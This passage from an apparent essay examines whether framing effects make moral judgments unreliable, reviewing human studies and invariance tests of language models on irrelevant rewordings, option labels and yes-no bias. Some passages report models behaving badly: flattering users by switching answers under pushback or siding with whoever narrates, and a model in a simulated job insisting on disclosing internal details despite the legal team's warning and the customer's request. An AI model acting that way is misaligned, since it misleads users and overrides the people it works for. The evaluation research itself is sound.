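Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepted the first premise for the sake of argument and rejected the second. A frame may influence a few people's judgments but not the rest, and hardly anyone thinks that justification requires a perfect process. She says that a frame determines a person's belief if that person would have had a contradictory belief had only the frame been different. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore has to show that frames are likely to determine beliefs, and he had not tried to estimate how likely this is.

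Demaree-Cotton used published experiments to estimate how often moral judgments depend on the order in which people read the cases, beginning with an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. In the experiment's scenario, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda. He knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles, and his has done 40,000. When Kathy asks which year had the defect, he tells her it was 1983, and she buys the car. Participants read three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend, and rated how immoral Nick's behaviour was in each. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88 percent rated the lie as worse when Kathy was a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton concluded that a participant's judgment had a 22 percent chance of depending on the order and a 78 percent chance of being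 the same in either order.

She did the same for every suitable study she knew of. These are some of her results:

| Judgment | What varied | Agreement in each version | Judgments unchanged, by her method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to sell a faulty car is worse if the buyer is a friend | Order | 88%, 66% | 78% |
| A harmful act is worse than a harmful omission | Order | 80%, 50% | 70% |
| An act is equally bad whether or not it happens to turn out badly | Order | 62%, 66% | 96% |
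| Diverting the trolley is acceptable | Order | 94%, 78% | 84% |
| Karl should not divert the trolley, in a case called Run Over | Order | 32%, 72% | 60% |
| One must shoot one person to save the others | "You" or "Jim" | 19%, 53% | 66% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley is acceptable | Order | 46%, 48% | No significant difference |

Across the 30 effects Demaree-Cotton counted, an average of 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same. The average would have been higher if she had included the comparisons in which the frame made no significant difference. She was inclined to think that 80 percent is good enough for at least initial justification, and argued that Sinnott-Armstrong had not shown otherwise.

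The 80 percent reliability she attributes to such judgments estimates how often a verdict would stay the same if the frame changed, not how often verdicts are true. A verdict that stays the same can be false in both frames. If the two frames are equally common, half of the 20 percent that would change are true. By the bound above, the truth ratio could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent.

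But Demaree-Cotton needs only the top of that range, because she is answering an argument that framing effects show intuitions to be unreliable. Sinnott-Armstrong declined to name a cutoff, but wrote that a belief is not justified if it is reasonable to give it a 45 percent chance of being false. Contradictions alone would establish that much error only if the flip rate were at least 90 percent, and no rate in Demaree-Cotton's table is close to that.

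His argument is much stronger against someone who knows that she would reverse her verdict on a particular case. One of her two verdicts is false, and happening to read one version first gives her no reason to prefer the verdict she ended up with. But she can't learn from a difference between two groups that she would reverse her own verdict.

### Reversals that cancel out

Demaree-Cotton's estimate is correct only if nobody switches against the trend. If 100 people had judged the car sale in both orders without remembering their earlier answers, 22 of them might have thought the lie worse towards a friend only when they read about the stranger first, and none the other way round. But the percentages would be the same, and still 22 points apart, if 34 people had switched in that direction and 12 in the opposite one. In that case, 46 people would have reversed their judgments.

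In general, if a share p of one group and a share q of the other give a verdict, the flip rate lies between

the difference between p and q, and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

The range is 22 to 46 percent for the car sale and 2 to 94 percent for pushing the man off the footbridge, where the groups gave almost the same answers. Demaree-Cotton lists the footbridge case among those that seem immune to order effects, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether individuals would have kept their verdicts.

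Changing the wording of a case can shift two groups' judgments in opposite directions. In a study by Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, which used the case of shooting one person to save the others, 19 percent of people without philosophical training thought that "you" must shoot, and 53 percent thought that "Jim" must. Among philosophers, 36 percent thought that "you" must and 9 percent thought that "Jim" must. If half of a mixed sample had been philosophers, agreement would have been about 28 percent for "you" and 31 percent for "Jim", and the change of wording would have seemed to make hardly any difference.

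McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They point out that a 20-point difference between groups does not mean that a randomly chosen person has an 80 percent chance of keeping her judgment. It also doesn't show how much people differ, since everyone might be swayed one time in five, or a fifth of people might be swayed every time. Demaree-Cotton had raised this question herself and admitted that the studies could not answer it.

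To measure individual reversals, researchers have to show the same people both versions. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is a narrower claim than that moral intuitions in general are unreliable. Participants in this design who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make the flip rate too low.

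### The same dilemma a week later

People also contradict themselves when the wording stays almost the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the characters' names to make the cases harder to recognize. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. A reversal is an answer that crossed the middle. Of these people, 241 also gave usable answers a third time, after another week.

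| Proposed action | Reversed by the second time | Reversed between the second and third | Highest possible truth ratio over the first two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poison gas away from five workers towards one | 20% | 16% | 90% |
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 16% | 17% | 92% |
| Cut one hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 16% | 15% | 92% |
| Smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group | 12% | 10% | 94% |
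| Push a man off a footbridge to save five people | 10% | 7% | 95% |
| Kill a patient for organs that would save five others | 8% | 6% | 96% |
| Average | 14% | 12% | 93% |

The last column applies the bound. It has no lower limit, because "should" and "should not" can both be false.

The reversals averaged 3.6 points out of a possible 6, so they were not mostly small slips around the middle of the scale. Fifty-four percent of participants reversed at least one answer, so the reversals did not come from just a few careless people. If everyone had been equally prone to reversal and the six cases had been independent, about 59 percent would have done so. Instability therefore seems to be spread fairly evenly across participants.

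A change of mind could also be a good sign, if people had thought about the case and found a reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little evidence of this. A considered change should last, but people who had reversed an answer once had about five times the odds of reversing it again. People who scored higher on an open-mindedness questionnaire were no more likely to reverse. Only 19 percent of the reversals came from people who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds, though the researchers concede that people often misreport why they change their minds.

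The bound holds whatever the reason for a reversal, because someone who changes her verdict in response to an excellent argument was still wrong either before or after. But the reason does help predict future mistakes. A person who responds to arguments may improve, whereas one who wavers will probably keep making as many mistakes.

These reversals also provide a baseline for studies of framing. If 14 percent of verdicts reverse over a week when the wording stays the same, and 20 percent reverse when it changes, the change in wording may be responsible for only a small part of the 20 percent. A study that attributes reversals to framing therefore needs a control group that reads the same version twice.

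Reversals don't capture every change. Between the first two sessions, 49 percent of all answers moved at least one point on the scale. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) argued that framing poses a problem for moral philosophy even if it rarely reverses a verdict, because it also changes how strong an intuition is. Someone who weighs a strong intuition about one case against a weak one about another could reach a different conclusion after a change of frame, even if both verdicts stayed the same.

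### Correcting one's own contradictions

People can sometimes remove a contradiction if they get another chance. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62 percent of pairs. This figure counts any difference, including one between two degrees of disapproval, so it is not a flip rate. The ratings in inconsistent pairs differed by only about 1.7 points on average.

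The participants then rated the cases again. Those who saw the cases on separate screens fully resolved 38 percent of their inconsistencies, compared with 52 percent when the two cases of a pair appeared together. Asking people outright whether their first answers were consistent led to no significant further improvement. Many inconsistencies remained, including some that people had acknowledged.

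The researchers conclude that we should not dismiss moral judgments as unreliable merely because first answers are often flawed. This seems right, but resolving a contradiction doesn't necessarily make a person's verdicts more accurate. She starts with one true verdict and one false one, and ends with either two true verdicts or two false ones. If she is no better than chance at choosing which to keep, the expected share of true verdicts stays at 50 percent.

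Seeing the cases together may itself also influence people's judgments. In *Moral preference reversals*, Rebekah Sager and her coauthors compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who judged the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who judged them side by side rated the indirect killing as worse. Comparing the acts may have drawn people's attention to the numbers saved. The reversal doesn't settle whether this corrected an oversight or distracted them from how the killing was done, which is a moral question.

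### How much does wording matter?

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that tested whether people judge differently when a description mentions gains, such as lives saved, rather than losses, such as lives lost. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Across the experiments that gave each version to a different group, d was 0.50, conventionally considered a medium effect.

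Published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small studies with weak results were scarce, and suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical missing results, which lowered d to 0.22, still significantly above zero.

These numbers are easier to compare with Demaree-Cotton's as percentages. If answers follow a bell curve and the line between the two verdicts lies midway between the group averages, the uncorrected d of 0.50 means that about 60 percent of people give a particular verdict in one frame and 40 percent give it in the other. That difference of about 20 points is the same as Demaree-Cotton's average. The corrected d of 0.22 corresponds to a difference of about 9 points. McDonald and colleagues say their evidence shows that moral intuitions are less reliable than she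 suggested. The averages don't support this, though reversals that cancel out in the averages might.

The experiments also vary little in the scenarios they use. Of the 243 estimates that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario, 207 came from a single problem or modified versions of it. In this problem, devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless a government acts. The government can choose a programme that will save 200 people for certain, or one that has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 percent of participants preferred it, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under it.

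Demaree-Cotton left this experiment out because it asked people what they favoured, not what was right. The bound also doesn't clearly apply to it. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone could reasonably think that either is permissible. She could then pick one on Monday and the other on Friday without contradicting herself.

Still, framing effects are real. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts research on framing, which has held up well, with research on how subtle cues sway people's judgments (priming), where many famous results failed to replicate. The dispute is mostly over how much framing matters. Joshua May argued that it affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) replied that framing would be a problem even if his estimates were correct. One reason, which McDonald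 and colleagues give in the later paper, is that the acceptable rate of error depends on the stakes. A 5 percent chance of error may be tolerable in a judgment about a white lie but not in a decision to withdraw treatment from a patient.

### Philosophers do no better

Philosophers' judgments also shift with the wording of a problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On problems like the one about the disease, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the risky programme when the description gave the number who would die, and 32 percent when it gave the number who would be saved. The figures for the other group were 83 and 43 percent.

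The order of the cases also affected how participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar and pushing someone into its path. When they read about the diversion first, 24 percent gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45 percent when they read about the push first. The effect was about the same size in philosophers as in other participants, and the study was large enough to have detected even a small difference. It was no smaller in philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases or who said they had held stable opinions about them beforehand.

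Half the participants were told to reflect, consider other ways of describing each case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. Schwitzgebel and Cushman wrote that this surprised them. Fifteen seconds is a short time for reflection, and a philosopher who spends months on an article may well do better. But testers who put experts' quick verdicts in an answer key should not expect them to be free of framing effects.

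### When is a difference irrelevant?

Some critics deny that the versions are equivalent. David Mandel argued that people naturally take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the certain programme really is more attractive when it is described in terms of people saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have had the same effect whether people read a problem first or second. Instead, people's second answers moved towards those the opposite wording usually produces, as if their first answers had anchored them. Experts familiar with such problems should also have known that the numbers were exact.

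The dispute about "you" and "Jim" is harder. Sinnott-Armstrong holds that it doesn't matter morally who the agent is. *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, a 2008 paper by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, reported a similar result in support of his argument. In their trolley case, 65 percent thought it permissible for "you" to kill one person to save five, and 90 percent thought it permissible for "John" to do so.

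Demaree-Cotton doubts that these versions are equivalent, because people know a great deal about themselves and nothing about John. Someone may know that her hands shake under pressure, or that she would never recover from having killed a person. Such facts could affect what she ought to do, so her two verdicts might both be true. This is plausible for some participants, but it is not obvious why such facts would make philosophers more likely to think they must shoot and non-philosophers less likely. Excluding the four results that compare "you" with someone else only raises Demaree-Cotton's average from 80 to 81 percent.

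Tests that change only the order of the cases are less open to this objection. Whether diverting the boxcar is permissible doesn't depend on what someone read beforehand, so if she would have approved of it in one order and condemned it in the other, one of those verdicts would have been false. This is true even if reading about the push first reminds people that diverting the boxcar also kills someone, which may be a reason to judge the diversion more harshly.

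### Are dilemmas a fair sample?

Most of this evidence comes from artificial dilemmas with strong reasons on both sides. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less in everyday moral judgment. Outside ethics, psychologists have found that framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong views, are personally involved or face an extreme case. Russ Shafer-Landau insisted that no rewording could change his belief that torturing and humiliating a child is wrong, and few people would doubt him.

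Studies that repeat easy and hard cases support her expectation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. On uncontroversial cases, more than 99 percent of answers agreed across participants, and individuals were also very consistent over time. On controversial cases, individual consistency ranged from 50 to 100 percent. In one of the paper's two studies, only 5 of the 52 participants answered every repeated case the same way each time. In a larger study, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 1,227 people judged such choices in five sessions and were also more consistent on some repeated cases than on others.

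However, Rehren (2020) concluded in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that dilemmas do not produce unusually unstable judgments. He had expected them to produce less stable judgments than general moral statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. He compared his results with an earlier survey in which 127 people rated such statements three times. Depending on the topic, 13 to 20 percent of those ratings reversed between the first two rounds and 10 to 15 percent between the last two, similar to the 14 and 12 percent for dilemmas.

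But the people in that survey answered again after about two and a half years, and a third time a year later, while the people who judged dilemmas answered again after a week. If opinions drift over time, equal rates of reversal over these different periods suggest that judgments about dilemmas are less stable. A fair comparison would ask the same people both kinds of question at the same interval.

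The bound depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose 5 percent of a person's moral judgments are about hard cases, where her flip rate is 20 percent, and the rest are about easy cases, where it is 1 percent. Her overall flip rate is about 2 percent, so her contradictions allow a truth ratio of up to 99 percent. On the hard cases alone, they allow at most 90 percent. The 90 percent bound is the relevant one for her if she mostly seeks advice about hard cases, and for anyone who mostly asks her about them.

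## Language models under changes that should not matter

Language models are well suited to invariance tests, in which testers change only details of a case that should not matter and check whether the verdict stays the same. If testers present each version in a new conversation, the model, unlike a person, can't remember its verdict on an earlier version. Testers can also easily repeat a question hundreds of times.

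### Running an invariance test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's verdicts about patient confidentiality depend on irrelevant details. A tester could take four steps:

1. Choose an irrelevant change, such as moving the case from Tuesday to Friday, swapping the order of the answer options or rewording the description.
2. Check that it is irrelevant. Reviewers who have not seen the model's verdicts read both versions and say whether anything that bears on the verdict has changed.
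3. Repeat the unchanged case several times with the same settings, to measure how often the verdict varies by chance.
4. Run the changed case and compare the two rates of disagreement.

The third step is necessary because models choose their words partly at random. If a model answers "wrong" in 90 percent of runs, two runs of the same case will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. If rewording the case lowers the share of "wrong" answers to 60 percent, a run of the original and a run of the reworded version will disagree 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the time. The rewording is responsible for only 24 of those 42 percentage points.

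*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that, on general-knowledge questions, reordering the answer options changed the answers of two of three commercial models about as often as asking the identical question again. A tester who had not repeated the question might have attributed all of these changes to the new order.

### Everyday quarrels, retold

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) followed all four steps. They took 2,939 posts about everyday quarrels from the forum that also supplied the longer cases in ETHICS. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the central conflict still present in all of them. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, and could also ask for more information.

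This produced 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original:

| Model | Small edits | Retelling | Persuasive remarks | Three runs on the original not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
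| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The small edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that the resulting flips were mostly random variation, since 7.5 percent is below 8.3 percent. But these figures are not comparable, because the last column counts a post if any of three runs disagreed, while the others compare a single run with the majority verdict. If the verdict on each unstable post varies between only two options, one more run on the original would differ from the majority at a third to two thirds of the rate in the last column, or 1.3 to 2.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 to 8.9 percent for DeepSeek V3. The small edits therefore probably did change some of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while DeepSeek's flips could all be chance.

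Retelling the story had a much larger effect. A third-person version flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts, and a version that kept the first person but removed the forum's special vocabulary flipped 21.3 percent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute these flips to point of view, but the original posts were already in the first person, so a change of person can't explain the 21.3 percent. Both versions also rewrote the whole text and removed the signs that it came from the forum, and either of these changes may matter more than who tells the story.

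The third-person version may also not be equivalent to the original. When a man writes that his wife started shouting first, a reader may reasonably wonder whether she would agree, but the reader will probably accept the same report from a neutral narrator as fact. Some of the flips could therefore be sensible responses to better evidence. If the versions are equivalent, the bound from contradictory judgments limits the models' truth ratio to about 88 percent across originals and retellings.

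The persuasive remarks are even less clearly irrelevant. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, and a good judge might change her verdict because of it. Other remarks contain almost no evidence. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models at first found no one at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models switched to blaming him.

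Some flips are less serious, because a verdict that changes from "the other person" to "no one" still clears the narrator. Across all the rewritten posts, 12.4 percent of verdicts flipped, and 58 percent of those flips, or about 7 percent of all verdicts, changed whether the narrator was to blame.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict. On 100 original posts, 22.8 percent of verdicts flipped when the model had to explain itself before deciding, and 22.5 percent flipped when the instructions were in the system prompt instead of the user's message. When the model received only the post and answered freely, 55.0 percent flipped. They concluded that the format of the question matters more than the way the story is told.

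That ranking is doubtful. The researchers chose the 100 posts so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, more than half of verdicts blamed only the other person, and that verdict was by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of posts whose verdicts were likely to flip. In the free-text condition, a model also had to sort the replies into categories, and two people who did the same sorting agreed on only 66 percent of replies. About a fifth of the free replies gave no verdict at all, and giving no verdict doesn't contradict an earlier one. Still, it is hard to see why moving an instruction should change who was at fault in a quarrel. Four models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, with an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent.

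### Unrelated stories and pictures

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed an unrelated short story or picture before the moral question. They collected 30 of each, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

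They measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of counting reversed verdicts. This avoids random variation, but the results are easy to misread. A 30-point shift could lower the probability of "wrong" from 95 to 65 percent, and "wrong" would still be the most likely answer.

The largest shifts were in small models. In 687 cases with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing that option by an average of 30 points. At least 21 of those points came from adding a story of any kind rather than from its mood, because unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral stories did in any model. Mood clearly affected Gemma 3 4B's judgments of everyday acts. Unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with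 no story, and by 53 points compared with a neutral one.

In 680 harder cases, stories shifted the probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Pictures had similar but weaker effects, though the researchers tried them only on small models. Stories had consistently smaller effects on GPT-4.1, the one large model in the main experiments, so the headline figure of 30 percent or more is weak evidence about the models most people use.

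Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and in two of them it made the effect larger. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering didn't help much either. In one case it linked the story to the dilemma by suggesting that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. As Shaw and colleagues point out, the model was considering what a person would be likely to do. A bad mood is relevant to that question, but not to whether the action is right. Some of these shifts may therefore reflect predictions about behavior rather than poor moral judgment.

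### Option labels

Changes to the answer options don't affect the story, so it is harder to argue that they are relevant. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto on what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The model had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which differed in who died. Across 50,000 scenarios, Llama 2 7B appeared to favour saving men, passengers and larger groups, among others.

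Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" but not the scenarios. The model's apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

A model that always chooses the same letter can appear to have moral preferences if one outcome is assigned to that letter more often than the other. For example, if saving the passengers is option (B) in 60 percent of the scenarios, a model that always answers "(B)" will save the passengers 60 percent of the time. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the original experiment. After they balanced the options, some models no longer showed a significant preference on several dimensions tested. Small changes to the question altered the preferences of every model they tried, but the models' accuracy remained high when the scenario was not a dilemma.

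### Inaction and the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared how models and people respond to moral dilemmas. According to an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. In a second study with 490 people, they found the same difference, and every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no".

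The tendency to say "no" is stronger evidence of error than the preference for inaction. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting someone die, and on that view a preference for inaction may be correct. But if a model answers "no" both when asked whether a doctor should withdraw treatment and when asked whether she should continue it, its advice depends on which question the user asked.

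Cheung and colleagues found no such tendency in people. According to 404 Media, their paper suggests that companies may introduce or strengthen the bias in post-training. This difference between models and people does not show that models are generally more sensitive to how a case is presented, a question that *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes as unsettled.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the bias in ten newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A model that tends to say "no" could be drawn to the word itself, to the option printed in that position, or to rejecting whatever it is asked about. Huang used 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials to separate these explanations. The basic measure is

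bias = probability of endorsing an action when this requires "yes" − probability of endorsing it when this requires "no"

Suppose a model answers "yes" 30 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes the same action. Its bias is 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60, a strong pull towards "no". A model that answered the two questions consistently would score 0.

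Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, scored −0.08, which is not significantly different from zero, so it would have passed an ordinary test for this bias. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model still favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42. Two opposite biases may have cancelled out in the ordinary test. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar hidden preference.

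More reasoning considerably reduced some of these biases but did not remove them in every model. The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model had no clear preference and nearly vanished where it had one. When models stated a decision in their own words, two other models agreed on what the decision was for 99.3 percent of the replies. These decisions also matched the deciding models' own ratings of each action fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87. A model's judgments can therefore be fairly stable even when a yes-or-no question distorts its answers. This is reassuring for people who ask for advice in ordinary conversation, but not for companies that use one-word answers to approve or reject requests.

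### Stable lists of moral features

Results on MORPH-1K, a test built by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, are more favourable. The test contains 1,000 short cases about topics such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Eight models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case but did not have to give a verdict.

The researchers then added noise in five conditions. In three, they inserted a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story from Shaw and colleagues. In the other two, they added irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. Two experts checked 30 of the cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

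To compare two lists, the researchers used a separate program that converted phrases into series of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and scored the similarity of any two phrases from −1 to 1. For each feature in one list, they took the score of its best match in the other, then averaged these scores. The noise often changed how many features a model named, but average similarity to the original list stayed between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model.

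To interpret these numbers, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases and used the average similarity as a floor. The floors for these models ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, and each model scored at least 0.16 above its own floor in every condition. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a serious failure.

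However, the floor is a very lenient standard. To beat it, a list only has to be more similar to the original than a list about some other case would be. This shows that the model is still discussing the right case, but not that it has noticed everything that matters. Suppose a model names ten features of a medical case, but when noise is added it omits the decisive one, that the patient refused treatment. If the nine remaining features match at 0.88 and the best match for the missing one is 0.60, the average is still 0.85, well above every floor.

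The method also makes each model look steadier than a single answer would, because the researchers ran every version three times and combined the lists. A feature that a model names in half of its runs will appear in a combined list 87.5 percent of the time.

A better standard would also measure the similarity between two sets of answers to the same unchanged case, and use it as a ceiling. A score of 0.85 under noise would be excellent if repeated answers scored 0.86, but would suggest that the noise had changed the answers if they scored 0.97. Testers could also score pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. If "the patient refused" and "the patient agreed" produced lists with a similarity of 0.85, the same score under noise would be no evidence that the model's answers still reflected the refusal.

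### Same features, different verdicts

The good results on MORPH-1K are compatible with the flipped verdicts in the other studies. Suppose a nurse asks whether to tell a patient's wife about his infectious illness. A model gives the patient's request for secrecy a weight of 51 and the danger to his wife a weight of 49. If an irrelevant story changes the weights to 49 and 51, the verdict reverses, but the model still mentions the same two features. A two-way verdict therefore exaggerates small changes near the dividing line. Fairly large changes, meanwhile, are hard to see in an average similarity score.

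Language models can change their judgments even in cases that are not finely balanced. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested how eleven leading models responded when a user disputed their answers. The effects were several times larger in borderline cases, but in the most affected models, cases they had answered with certainty still accounted for about half of the total effect.

The studies also tested different models. Apart from Huang's follow-up, the option-label and inaction studies tested models released by 2024, and most of the results on retelling and distraction come from models released by early 2025. Newer models may no longer have some of these weaknesses.

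In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Irrelevant remarks, such as talk about the weather, did not shift the models' recommendations on average, though reversals in opposite directions could have cancelled out. This is some evidence that the models' moral judgments are stable under changes that should not matter.

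Other irrelevant changes still affected the models' recommendations. Swapping the order of the arguments for and against an action reversed 13 to 22 percent of recommendations, depending on the model. Presenting the arguments in separate messages rather than in a single message reversed 10 to 24 percent. The models tended to give more weight to whichever argument came last, but this tendency was significant only when the arguments came in separate messages. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero and ran each conversation once. Since this setting does not make commercial models fully predictable, an unknown share of the reversals may be due to chance.

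*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the model could stop a chemical leak immediately or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. Each scenario had five wordings with the same facts and five levels of stakes. In the most extreme case, changing the wording moved the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a particular action by 99 percentage points. The study ran each wording of its main dilemmas 100 times, so the standard error of each share is at most 5 points, and chance can't explain the results.

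Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. These are the largest gaps across three scenarios and five levels of stakes, so they don't show how models typically behave. Either action in the dilemmas was also defensible by design, which probably made reversals more likely. Still, the gaps show that a current model can choose an action almost always under one wording and almost never under another. A tester who only repeated a single wording would have missed this.

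### When a perfect score means little

System A, which answered "wrong" in every case, would pass any invariance test. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with MORPH-1K. A model that listed "harm, fairness and honesty" for every case would get a perfect score even though its answers didn't depend on the cases.

Real models can come close to this. In one of Libert and colleagues' scenarios, a customer asks a financial company's assistant about the company's data policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the details directly instead of linking to the policy, whatever the wording or stakes. Transcripts show that it insisted on this even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its rigidity looked like a firm commitment to openness when only the wording and stakes changed, so a tester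 also needs changes that should alter the verdict.

Libert and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for stability alone might produce rigid rule-following, and they recommend using their scores to check finished models rather than to train them. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example in which only stability improved. The researchers trained a model with rewards for its own moral arguments. Reversals caused by reordering the options fell from 14.3 to 6.6 percent on ambiguous cases. But when the model heard a conflict from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, 44.0 percent of the time compared with 45.3.

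The same study found that showing the untrained model four worked examples reduced reversals further. With arbitrary examples, reversals fell to 4.3 percent, but the model sided with the narrator slightly more often, 48.8 percent of the time. With carefully chosen examples, reversals fell to 2.1 percent and siding with the narrator fell to 26.8 percent. Reordering the options alone would have shown only a small difference between the two sets of examples. It would not have shown that the model was nearly twice as likely to tell both parties to a quarrel that they were right when given the arbitrary examples.

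## Measuring how well an answer indicates the truth

A system that answers "wrong" in every case passes any invariance test, yet its answers are no evidence about any particular act. To find out how much evidence a verdict provides, a tester compares the system's answers with an answer key and counts each combination. System B from the earlier example, which judged 900 wrong acts and 100 permissible ones, gives this table:

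| | Wrong acts | Permissible acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B answers "wrong" | 810 | 20 | 830 |
| B answers "permissible" | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The columns show how B responds to each kind of act. Its hit rate, the share of wrong acts that it calls wrong, is 810 ÷ 900 = 0.90. Its false-alarm rate, the share of permissible acts that it calls wrong, is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20. The likelihood ratio of "wrong" is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5.

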